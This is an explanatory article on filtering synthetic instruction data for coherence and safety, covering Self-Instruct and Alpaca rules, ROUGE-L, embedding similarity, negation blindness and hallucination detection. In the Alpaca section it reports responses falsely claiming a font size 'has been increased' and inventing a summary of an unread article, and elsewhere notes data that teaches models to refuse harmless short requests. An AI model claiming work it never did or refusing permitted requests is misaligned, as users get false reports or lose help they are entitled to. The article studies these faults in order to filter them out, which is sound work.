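# Quality filtering of synthetic instruction data for coherence and safety

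## What synthetic instruction data is and what a filter has to guarantee

Synthetic instruction data consists of pairs of instructions and responses that a language model generates and developers use to train a language model. Before training, a quality filter scores the pairs and discards those with low scores. Developers need this filter because models generate text quickly and cheaply but not reliably, and the trained model will imitate the pairs that remain.

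### Training on instructions and responses

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, but it still has to learn to act as an assistant. When Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Instruct*, gave instructions to GPT-3, OpenAI's pre-trained model of 2020, it usually produced irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Developers fix this with fine-tuning (here also "instruction tuning"), a second and much shorter round of training on instructions paired with good responses.

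The model receives the instruction x as fixed text, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the response y, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by minimising −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). This formula has no term for truth, sense or harm, so training makes wrong answers more probable in the same way as right ones. Before training, whoever chooses the data must therefore decide which answers the model should imitate.

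People used to supply that data. Lambert's textbook on this stage of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that humans were once the only source of good enough responses, but that this assumption "rapidly broke down" as models improved. Lambert's lecture slides say that for instruction data, "synthetic has largely won". Price and speed are the obvious reasons. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) adds that human-written data is scarce because of privacy constraints and the need for experts in many fields.

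The model that generates the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The teacher is often larger or better at the task. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family. Many of the prompts came from real users or older datasets, but models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses. Some developers have dropped the separate fine-tuning stage. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic pre-training corpus that already includes instruction following, so a filter can act on even more of the student's training data.

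### How a pipeline produces the pairs

Many later pipelines broadly follow Self-Instruct, which starts from 175 tasks that Wang et al. and their labmates wrote by hand. Each task has one instruction and one instance, which consists of an output and, if the task needs one, an input.

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by humans and two that the model wrote in earlier rounds. It numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and leaves Task 9 blank. GPT-3 continues the list, and the continuation is a new instruction.
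2. The same model then sees the new instruction after 31 labelled examples and answers whether it is a classification task, one whose answers come from a small fixed set of labels.
3. For an ordinary task the model writes an input and then the output. Given "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels", it produced the input "hello" and the output "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".
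4. For a classification task the order flips: the model writes a label first and then an input to fit it. Without the flip, a task such as spotting grammar errors mostly got grammatical sentences as inputs, and so nearly always the same label.

New instructions join the pool and the loop repeats. After simple filtering by length, keywords and word overlap, Wang and colleagues had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, for about $600 in fees. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, which GPT-3 itself had generated. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks.

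That gain is weak evidence that the data is good. The starting model could barely follow instructions, and it improved even though the researchers' own audit found a flaw in nearly half of the instances they sampled. A student model can evidently learn the question-and-answer format from a set full of mistakes, so a better benchmark score does not show that the training examples are sound.

Later methods do not need the seed tasks. Chat models read conversations in a fixed template, with special markers around each message. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. Because the model had trained on text in that format, it continued with a plausible user message, which the researchers then sent back to get a response. They collected 4 million message-response pairs this way. In a related experiment, *Extracting alignment data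 in open models* (2025) reports that a student model trained on about 930,000 examples extracted from a model did about as well as one trained on the original dataset, except on one benchmark.

Better teacher models produce a smaller share of bad examples, but they still produce some. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) had models reason step by step before writing each instruction, but still added a filter because even the strongest models wrote some instructions that were not well defined or had no answer.

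### What makes it alignment data

Alignment data here means data that developers include to teach helpfulness, honesty, refusal of harmful requests or adherence to a written policy. The definition depends on purpose, so a dull, accurate answer about train timetables can count if it is there to keep the student from refusing too much. This sense is more useful here than the broader one used by Xu and colleagues, who call everything Magpie generates "alignment data", although more than half of it consists of ordinary requests for information.

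Examples that teach refusal are usually a small part of the data. In the Olmo 3 set, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts, or 4%, come from safety datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists 4,000 safety examples and 497,000 instruction-following examples from the same earlier collection. A filter that wrongly discards a few thousand examples could therefore remove most of what the student would have learned about refusing without visibly harming its general ability.

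Some developers generate synthetic instruction data from an explicit policy. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA based its safety responses on a written policy, then removed any that a content classifier flagged as unsafe. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, describing the values the company wants the model to have. Claude uses that document to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses. In both cases, a filter has to check whether responses follow the document, as well as whether they are fluent and accurate.

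### Five properties of an example worth keeping

Suppose a teacher model generates the instruction "How can I fall asleep faster tonight?" and a response to it. The pair should meet five conditions before it is used for training, and each can fail even when those above it in the table are met.

| Property | A pair that lacks it |
|---|---|
| The example is well formed | The response reads "Keep the bedroom cool and dark, and try to" and breaks off |
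| The instruction makes sense | The instruction has become "How can I fall asleep faster than a pillow's Tuesday?"; the response is a complete sentence about dark bedrooms |
| The response answers the instruction correctly | "Keep the bedroom cool and dark, and drink a strong coffee just before bed" |
| The content meets the safety standard | "Take a relative's prescription sleeping pills with a glass of wine" |
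| Training on it does not make the model less safe | "Sure! Keep the bedroom cool and dark, and leave your phone in another room", in a dataset where this kind of answer happens to weaken the student's refusals |

A program can check good form without understanding the text: it can confirm that the fields are there, the text is complete, and the same phrase does not repeat for a page. Sense and correctness are harder to check. Together they cover semantic coherence (the instruction makes sense, and the response answers it without contradicting it or itself) and factual accuracy. These failures occur in real data. In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 answered the instruction "The house on fire! go!" with four steps for filling a pan with water, and the response to "What is your salary?" is a fragment of Python code.

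A response can answer the question as asked and still be unsafe, as the advice about pills and wine may well do. When the instruction is a harmful request, the correct response under most safety policies is a refusal, but a scorer that rewards direct answers will rank that refusal last. Discarding every pair with a harmful instruction also fails, because it removes the refusals that the student is supposed to learn from.

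Some direct evidence supports checking properties separately. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) planted known failures in synthetic datasets and compared two kinds of filter. One checked for hallucination, meaning claims the source text doesn't support, and the other used a reward model, which gives each response a single score for overall quality. The two rejected largely different examples. This covers only part of the list above, but it suggests that even a good overall score will miss some failures.

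Unlike the other requirements, safety after training can't be judged from the text of a single pair, because it also depends on the student and the rest of the dataset. Researchers have found that training on some datasets with no harmful content makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Sound examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes safety data that paired short requests ("Write…", "Explain…") almost only with refusals. Even if each refusal was right, the student could learn to refuse short requests in general. To counter this, the researchers added short harmless requests with the same openings.

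The final test is therefore on the trained model, but even that test may not reveal what caused a change in its behavior. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter models across their training stages on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. For the Instruct version, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% before fine-tuning to 3.0% after. It rose during the next stage, which trains on preferences between responses, and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Both the data and the training objective changed from stage to stage, so these figures cannot show which examples, if any, were responsible.

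### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) describes every selection method as two parts: a utility function v that assigns each example x a number, and a selection mechanism that uses the number to make a decision. Most filters use a threshold τ and keep x if v(x) ≥ τ. The score can be as crude as 1 for any text longer than ten tokens and 0 for the rest, or it can come from another model. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a small judge model to rate each synthetic pair from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5, and kept those rated 4 or 5.

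A filter of this kind can only remove examples. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a project on German law, a model checked 31,777 generated question and answer pairs against the text of the statute and kept 23,905, or 75%. That percentage alone is weak evidence of how well the model judged the pairs, because some of the 7,872 it discarded may have been fine and some of those it kept may be wrong.

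A filter can make two kinds of error: keeping bad examples and discarding good ones. Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed examples that are bad. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are unsafe, and a filter catches 90% of the unsafe pairs but wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It removes 900 unsafe pairs and 1,980 sound ones, leaving 100 unsafe pairs in the set. Recall is 90%, but precision is only about 31%. Low precision is hard to avoid when bad examples are rare. A stricter threshold will catch more of the remaining 100 unsafe pairs, but it will also remove more sound ones.

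Discarding good examples can skew a dataset, even when a teacher model can write replacements for cents, because the losses are rarely random. Albalak and colleagues cite work on web text in which a blocklist of words disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities. Yu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in synthetic instructions. Scores differed by topic, so a single threshold for the whole set changed the mix of topics. They switched to generating several instructions from each prompt and keeping the best of each group.

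Errors also accumulate across filters. Developers usually run several in a row, and Albalak and colleagues recommend starting with those that need the least compute, so that the more demanding ones have fewer examples to process. But if five filters each wrongly discard 5% of the sound examples that reach them, only about 77% survive (0.95⁵). Bad examples with flaws that none of the five can detect survive at about the same rate.

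## Filtering by length, keywords and word overlap

The filters that need the least compute usually run first. Most of them are surface filters, which check the form of a text, such as its length, the words it contains and how much it overlaps with other texts. They are good at removing broken and repetitive examples, but they miss answers that are fluent but wrong, because they don't check what the text means.

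### The rules in Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, a program checked each new instruction before adding it to the pool, and also checked the inputs and outputs GPT-3 wrote for it. The table lists the rules the paper names, the defect each one targets, and an invented example of good data that the rule would also discard.

| Rule | Defect it targets | Sound example it would discard |
|---|---|---|
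| Keep a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L with every existing one is below 0.7 | Near copies of tasks already in the pool | "Translate the following sentence into German", if the pool has the same task for French |
| Discard instructions that contain words such as "image", "picture" or "graph" | Tasks that a text-only model cannot do | "Explain what a bar graph is" |
| Discard instructions that are too short or too long | Fragments and run-on text | "What is photosynthesis?", if the minimum is four words |
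| Discard outputs that repeat the input | Echoing the question instead of answering it | A request to correct a sentence that has no mistakes |
| Discard exact copies of an instance | Repeated training on the same text | None, since the copy adds nothing |
| Discard instances with the same input but different outputs | Contradictory answers, such as two labels for one review | Two good poems on the same subject |

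The paper does not give its length limits, but Stanford Alpaca, which reused the pipeline in 2023, published code that discards instructions of three words or fewer and those of more than 150. The code also discards any instruction that begins "Write a program", because the generating model kept adding those words to other tasks, which left it unclear whether the response should be a program or the result. Rules like this are based on patterns noticed in one model's output, so they may stop being useful when the generator changes.

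Alpaca's keyword list has 18 entries, including "music", "map" and "plot". The filter therefore removes a request to summarize the plot of *Hamlet*, although a text-only model can answer it.

The larger weakness is that no Self-Instruct rule tests whether the output answers the instruction. The rules that involve the output only check whether it matches some other piece of text.

### How ROUGE-L works

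ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed it for grading machine-written summaries against human ones. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a text X of m words and a text Y of n words:

R = LCS(X, Y) / m

P = LCS(X, Y) / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

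R is the share of X's words that belong to the common subsequence, and P is the share of Y's words that do. The constant β sets how much R counts relative to P. With β = 1, they count equally and the formula simplifies to 2 × LCS / (m + n). The score runs from 0 to 1, and benchmark tables often show it multiplied by 100.

Take these two instructions:

- "List three reasons why people should get vaccinated" (8 words)
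- "List three reasons why people should not get vaccinated" (9 words)

All eight words of the first instruction occur in the second in the same order, so the LCS is 8 and the score is 2 × 8 / (8 + 9) = 16/17, or about 0.94. Because this is well above 0.7, the program discards whichever instruction it processes later as a duplicate, even though the two have opposite meanings.

No threshold can separate a trivial change from a reversal of meaning, because adding "today" to the end of the first instruction also gives 16/17. The problem is worse for longer instructions. Adding "not" to a 16-word instruction, about the average length in *Self-Instruct*, gives 32/33, or 0.97.

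The program can make the opposite error just as easily. "Name a few arguments in favour of immunisation" shares no word with the first instruction, so the LCS and the score are both 0, and the program keeps both instructions as if they were unrelated tasks.

The score is sensitive to word order, which reflects some changes in meaning but not all. In an example from Lin, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 against the reference sentence "police killed the gunman", while "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. A filter that removes sentences scoring above 0.7 would correctly drop the first, which only changes the tense, and keep the second, which changes who does the killing.

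The vaccination error is more worrying for alignment data. A student model often has to respond differently to requests that differ by a word or two, and training on pairs of such requests is a natural way to teach the difference. A word-overlap rule tends to keep only one member of each pair.

Used this way, ROUGE-L compares instructions only with other instructions, so the score does not change if the response to the vaccination question lists three false reasons.

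### What passed the filter

One of the researchers behind the pipeline audited the filtered data by hand. According to *Self-Instruct*, the audit covered 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each:

| Part of the example | Share judged sound |
|---|---|
| Instruction (sets a real task) | 92% |
| Input (suits the instruction) | 79% |
| Output (answers correctly and acceptably) | 58% |
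| All three together | 54% |

The estimate that 54% of examples had no flaws rests on one person's judgment of a sample of 200, and a sample that size gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Even if the true share were 61%, nearly four in ten examples would be flawed. At 54%, roughly 38,000 of the 82,439 instances would be.

The rules were weakest for outputs, 42% of which failed the audit, compared with only 8% of instructions. The audit covered only examples that had passed the rules, so it cannot be used to estimate how many bad ones the rules had removed.

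Some failures would be hard to notice without knowing the subject. In one example, the instruction is a question about how a buyer can pay for a car in bitcoin without revealing his identity. The response fluently describes a scheme in which the buyer creates an unsigned payment, which the seller then signs with his own private key. That cannot work, since only the buyer's key can release the buyer's coins. The response is a reasonable length, is on topic and does not repeat the question, so a surface filter would be unlikely to reject it.

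### Faults in the Alpaca data

Stanford researchers built the Alpaca dataset with a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They obtained 52,000 examples for less than $500. However, the filter became weaker, because Alpaca's code checks that each example has instruction, input and output fields but applies its length, keyword and overlap rules only to the instruction.

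The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which documents a corrected copy of the data, lists ten kinds of fault. Comparing the card's examples with the filter code suggests how several of them got through:

- One instruction asks for a 200-word summary of "the given article", and the input is only a link to a BBC page. The generator could not open the link and invented a summary about protests in Belarus. The code does not examine inputs.
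- Another asks for the classification of a shape. The input is the words "Picture Attached", with no picture, and the response is "Triangle". The word "picture" is on the keyword list, but the code searches for it only in the instruction.
- A request to create "a graphic or logo" also passed. The code matches whole words, so "graph" on the list does not catch "graphic".
- The answer to "Should I invest in stocks?" runs straight into a second task, about finding the noun in a sentence. The code separates examples at a line of three hash signs, and here the generator had written two.
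- A request for the area of a 4 cm by 5 cm rectangle has an empty response. The code requires an output field but does not require any text in it.

Better surface rules could fix most of these problems. A developer could discard empty responses, search the input as well as the instruction, and reject tasks that depend on a link. These are oversights in one script, so they are weak evidence about the limits of surface filtering in general.

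The card estimates that about 80% of the maths problems have incorrect answers, though it does not explain how its maintainers arrived at the figure. In one case, the generator was asked to convert 25 m to km and answered "25km". Rules about length, keywords or repetition can't distinguish this from the correct answer, "0.025km", so a program would have to do the conversion to catch the error.

Some of the faults also affect honesty. In one example, the instruction is "Increase the font size to 12 points", and the response is that the font size "has been increased", although no font had changed. A student model that imitates this response is learning to claim work it has not done, and one that imitates the summary of the unseen BBC page is learning to invent what it cannot look up. The card gives no counts for each fault, so the size of the effect is unclear.

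### The case for cheap rules

*Self-Instruct* argues that most of its flawed examples can still teach a model to follow instructions because they are in the correct format or partly correct. The results partly support this. GPT-3's 33-point gain on the benchmark of unfamiliar tasks brought it almost level with InstructGPT-001, an OpenAI model trained on private user data and human annotations, which scored 40.8.

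Performance on that benchmark levelled off after a few hundred instructions, so GPT-3 probably learned the format of an answer and little else. The scoring was also lenient, because it used ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers with reference answers.

The same paper has evidence that errors in the data hurt the student's performance. The researchers kept the instructions and inputs but had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten data did 10% better in a human evaluation on 252 practical tasks. So the original data was good enough to produce a large improvement, but its poor responses limited that improvement. Neither evaluation measured whether the student refused harmful requests, and a dataset that is good enough to teach format may not be good enough to teach refusal.

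More recent evidence also favours simple methods, at least for reasoning. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared filtering strategies on maths, code and science questions. For each strategy, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on it and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, but none improved the scores significantly.

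The length of a language model's response to a question was one of the best signals for choosing questions. Selecting by response length, or by a model's rating of difficulty, worked better than filters based on embeddings or on fastText, a small and fast text classifier. Length probably works because harder questions take longer to answer. Measuring it takes little compute once the response exists, but it doesn't indicate whether the response is correct.

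These findings may not generalize. The answers came mostly from DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable teacher than GPT-3, so an answer filter presumably had fewer bad examples to remove. The benchmarks also tested problem-solving, and a filter that doesn't improve maths scores might still remove examples that teach a model to make things up.

Cost is a more straightforward argument. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, generated 214,528 short conversations, each ending in two alternative responses, and used a larger model to choose the better response. Before that step they applied surface rules:

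1. Pattern matching stripped out introductions such as "Certainly! Here's a Reddit-style post".
2. A length filter matched the generated conversations to the lengths found in a human dataset and discarded extreme cases.
3. A repetition filter discarded any conversation containing a five-word sequence that occurred in more than 5% of all conversations, or more than twice within that one.

About half of the conversations passed the filters. Generating the whole set cost $15.56, while judging the 105,882 that passed cost $1,052.67, partly because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. At the same rate, judging every conversation would have cost about $2,130. Many of the discarded conversations may have been sound, but generating replacements was much cheaper than judging everything.

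The repetition filter is also useful because generated text is known to be repetitive. Banerjee and colleagues gave the generator a different persona, a short description of an imaginary user, for each conversation, but it still reused a small number of templates. A count over the whole dataset reveals this repetition, which a judge reading one conversation at a time could not detect.

### Surface rules in current pipelines

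Developers still use surface rules to catch defects in form. The pipeline for the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* removes responses with unfinished reasoning, excessive repetition or too many Chinese characters. It also removes responses that mention other model developers or their training cut-off dates. This last rule is useful when other companies' models wrote the responses, because a student model could otherwise learn to introduce itself as one of them. Searching for names is an easy way to find these responses.

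To filter out requests to generate images, the Olmo 3 developers replaced the keyword list with a classifier that sorts prompts by topic, which should avoid removing questions about bar graphs. The same filtering stage also checks more than surface features, for example by running generated code against test cases.

Word overlap is still the natural way to find copied text. *Olmo 3* uses it to remove benchmark questions from the training data, since a model that has memorized the questions will get an inflated score. The filter looks for training examples that contain at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. It needed exceptions because stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols produced false matches.

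Rules about vocabulary are riskier. *JT-DA* (2025), which trains models to analyse tables, discards reasoning that repeats ten-word sequences, a fair sign that the model is stuck in a loop. It also discards reasoning dominated by words from a fixed list of fillers, which includes contrastive conjunctions (words like "but" and "however"). Those words often mark where the reasoning corrects a mistake, so the rule may remove some of the more careful examples.

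The original Self-Instruct rules are still available in CAMEL-AI, an open-source framework for building systems of AI agents. Its documentation lists filters for length, keywords, opening punctuation, non-English opening letters and ROUGE similarity. The data pipeline includes some filters by default, and developers can add their own. All the ready-made filters test the instruction, so responses go unchecked unless a developer adds a filter for them.

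Other pipelines use surface rules only as a first pass. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes one that prepares instructions for reinforcement learning. It first kept only English text, removed empty dialogues and applied length limits, which left 341,000 examples. It then removed near-duplicates by comparing embeddings and used language models to filter out instructions that were incomplete, contradictory or unclear. These later checks removed 131,000 examples, more than a third, and left 210,000. The paper does not report how many of the removed examples were near-duplicates and how many were incoherent.

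## Checking meaning with embeddings and likelihoods

Developers can check meaning in two ways that take fairly little computation and don't require a large model to grade every example. They can convert texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and compare the lists, or they can measure how well a language model predicts one half of an example from the other. Both methods are good at finding answers unrelated to the question, and embeddings also find repeated tasks, but neither method is good at finding answers that are on topic but wrong.

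### Cosine similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Developers train it on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase. Training moves the lists for related texts closer together and those for unrelated texts further apart, so texts on the same subject end up with similar lists.

The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

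cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here d is the number of entries in each list, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we draw the two lists as arrows from the same point, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

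Computing the embeddings is the slow step, since each text takes one pass through the embedding model. Comparing two embeddings then takes only a little arithmetic, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 78,000 instructions make about 3 billion pairs.

### Removing duplicates in meaning

"List three reasons why people should get vaccinated" and "Name a few arguments in favour of immunisation" are much the same request, but they share no words, and a filter based on word overlap would keep both. Their embeddings should be close together, so developers use cosine similarity to remove duplicates in meaning as well as in wording.

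Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, give a full procedure. They built POLLUX, a benchmark for language models in Russian, and needed synthetic instructions to train judge models for it. Three models generated 78,000 instructions, which the researchers filtered as follows, comparing each one only with others of the same task type:

1. They computed an embedding for every instruction and removed those with a cosine similarity above 0.8.
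2. They computed chrF, a score for how many short sequences of characters two texts share. They removed instructions scoring above 0.8 and accepted those below 0.3 as original.
3. For the doubtful cases in between, they set thresholds from instructions that human experts had written. Within each task type, they took the 95th percentile of the experts' scores, the value that only 5% exceed, for both cosine similarity and chrF.
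4. If an instruction exceeded either threshold, a model judge decided whether it was really a duplicate, and the researchers deleted it if so.

Only 26,000 instructions remained, a third of the original set. (The total removed includes some with too much non-Russian text.)

The thresholds in the third step allow for some kinds of task being naturally repetitive. On a measure of repeated phrases, the experts' own instructions for modifying code scored 39.2, while those for creative brainstorming scored 0. A single threshold strict enough for brainstorming would delete many sound coding tasks.

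Step 2 misses some reworded copies. A copy with a cosine similarity of 0.78 and very few characters in common counts as original, so it never reaches the judge. The vaccination and immunisation requests could both pass the filter this way.

It is also unclear whether the filter improved diversity. Martynov and colleagues describe the smaller set as more diverse, but they report that the mean cosine distance between instructions fell from 0.380 to 0.349, which normally means the instructions are more alike. Either the figures are similarities mislabeled as distances, or the filter made the set less diverse.

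### Testing whether a response is on topic

Cosine similarity can also show whether a response is relevant to its instruction. It should flag pairs like the one in *Self-Instruct* where the answer to "What is your salary?" was a fragment of Python code.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how well the score separates real answers from unrelated ones. They had five language models answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared each answer with the replies people had posted. They then repeated the comparison after replacing each answer with one a model had written for a different question. With one widely used embedding model, the average similarity was about 0.29 for real answers and 0.05 for mismatched ones. The difference was about twice the typical spread of the scores, which is a very large effect.

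The same score barely separated the five models, whose averages all fell between 0.286 and 0.292. This may mean that cosine similarity is insensitive to quality, or that the five models, all of similar size, were about equally good. Three model judges also found only small differences between them, and the study has no human ratings to settle the question.

A filter for synthetic data usually has no human replies to compare with, so it has to compare the response with the instruction. The result from Krishnappa and colleagues suggests that this comparison would catch gross mismatches, but they did not test it. They do show a useful way to check any such score, which is to shuffle the answers and see how far the scores fall.

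### Choosing examples close to trusted ones

A developer with a few examples of the desired behaviour can use them as seeds and select the candidates closest to them. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, call their version of this method RDS+, where RDS stands for representation-based data similarity. It does not need a separate embedding model, because it uses the internal activations of the model that the developer plans to train:

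1. The model reads each candidate, instruction and response together. For every token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. RDS+ averages these lists, giving later tokens more weight.
2. It does the same for the seeds, of which there are typically tens to hundreds.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between every candidate and every seed.
4. It goes through the seeds in turn, each time adding the closest candidate that it has not already chosen, until the set is large enough. Taking turns keeps one seed with many close neighbours from filling the whole set.

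The researchers tested the method on a pool of 5.8 million examples. In one experiment they selected 10,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks and trained a separate model for each. In another they selected a single set of 326,000 for all seven. The table shows average scores for Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Selection method | 10,000 per benchmark | 326,000 for all |
|---|---|---|
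| RDS+ | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Embedding model GTR-base | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Embedding model NV-Embed-v2 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 41.1 | 47.5 |

NV-Embed-v2 topped a leading embedding benchmark at the time, yet it did worse here than the older GTR-base and, in the larger experiment, worse than random choice. A high rank on a general benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how well an embedding model will select training data.

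RDS+ had an advantage over random choice because its seeds came from the same kinds of task as the benchmarks. When the researchers used seeds from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests, RDS+ worked almost as well with the first pool, scoring 50.4. With a second pool and a newer model, it scored 67.3, well below the 74.7 for random choice and the 76.1 for RDS+ with benchmark seeds. So the method depends heavily on how well the seeds represent everything the student should learn.

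If none of the seeds for an alignment dataset is a refusal, the refusals in the pool will probably be far from every seed, and the filter will leave most of them out. Ivison and colleagues did not analyse the safety of their trained models, so they would not have seen this effect. Developers can also reverse the comparison and remove candidates that resemble known harmful examples.

### Contradictions that look like paraphrases

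Embeddings are particularly weak at handling negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with two others. One is a near-paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters had scored at 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The other is the original sentence with a negation added. Nine embedding models gave the paraphrase similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negated sentence between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models scored the negated sentence higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

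To see whether this was typical, Cao used a large collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. A program produced a negated version of the first sentence in each pair, and Cao checked whether the embedding models placed the original closer to its negation or to its partner:

| Human rating of the pair | Share of cases where the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (different subjects, or little more than a shared topic) | 99% |
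| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly the same meaning) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly or exactly the same meaning) | about 23% |

The first row is not necessarily a fault, since a sentence has more in common with its own negation than with a sentence about something else. The last row is a more serious problem for a filter, because in nearly a quarter of cases a contradiction scored higher than a sentence that people considered almost equivalent. In those cases, no threshold can remove the contradiction and keep the near-equivalent sentence.

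*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) cites findings that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have very similar embeddings. An example in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compares a reference answer with several other sentences. The answer's negation was the second most similar to it, after the conclusion of the model's response.

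A duplicate filter based on embeddings may therefore still discard one of two opposite requests, as a filter based on word overlap does with "should get vaccinated" and "should not get vaccinated".

Developers can reduce the problem. Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions from each position in the list, so Cao measured which positions contribute more to a sentence's similarity to its paraphrase than to its similarity to its negation. Giving those positions more weight made the scores noticeably more sensitive to negation without retraining the embedding model. Cao recommends using these weights only where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* instead retrains the embedding model on synthetic examples of negated and hedged sentences.

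### Wrong answers on the right subject

Unlike negation, a false statement may have no word that marks it. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Australia?" "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities and fit the question in the same way. Embedding models learn from the contexts that texts share, and their training objective does not include truth, so the two answers should end up in about the same place relative to the question. Marín calls this a working hypothesis and does not claim a proof for every embedding model.

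Longer answers can have the same problem. For a test set, Marín had a person answer questions from memory. Some answers used the right vocabulary but got the facts wrong. In one answer about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, the person invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals but used only financial terms. Errors that bring in words from another subject should be easier to detect. For example, an answer about the gene-editing tool CRISPR that describes the repair of misfolded proteins uses words that a correct answer would not.

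Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured the consequences for systems that answer from source documents. This resembles the task of checking synthetic answers that a model generated from a text. Sinha's detector combined embedding similarity with two related scores. For each dataset, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the false answers and then counted how many correct answers the detector wrongly flagged:

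| Dataset | Source of the false answers | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped from other questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Responses by six newer models | 88% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

The detector separated swapped answers perfectly, consistent with the findings on mismatched Reddit answers. On HaluEval, it flagged everything. Sinha got the same result on HaluEval using only embedding similarity, including with a large OpenAI embedding model.

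RAGTruth is the best evidence of the three because its errors occurred in ordinary model output, and a filter that wrongly flags 88% of correct answers would be useless. The 50% for WikiBio is very uncertain because about 92% of the 238 texts contained errors, leaving only around 19 correct ones. ChatGPT wrote the HaluEval answers because researchers had asked it for false ones, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations.

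A better comparison can recover some of the signal. For answers that should draw on a source text, Marín divides the angle between the response and the question by the angle between the response and the source. A ratio below 1 means that the response is closer to the question than to the source, as if it had restated the question and ignored the source. On 10,000 HaluEval questions, a correct answer had a higher ratio than a false one about 80% of the time. This is compatible with Sinha's result, because a score can be right in most comparisons and still flag a large share of correct answers when the threshold is set to catch 95% of false ones. Marín also warns that text written on instruction to be false carries traces of that instruction, so the 80% may be too optimistic for ordinary errors.

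The errors can be detected. When Sinha asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the HaluEval answers, it wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct ones, though it caught only 67% of the false ones. For a fairer comparison, the embedding detector's threshold can be relaxed to catch the same 67%. Sinha found that it still flagged about 78% of correct answers at that setting.

### Setting a threshold

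The meaning of a cosine similarity score depends on the embedding model. For sentence pairs whose similarity people rated between 0 and 0.2, Cao found that most embedding models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but those of the E5 family gave scores between 0.6 and 1. All the models ranked pairs in roughly the same order as the human raters, so they differ mainly in scale. Even so, a developer who switches to an E5 model and keeps a duplicate threshold of 0.8 could delete instructions that have almost nothing in common.

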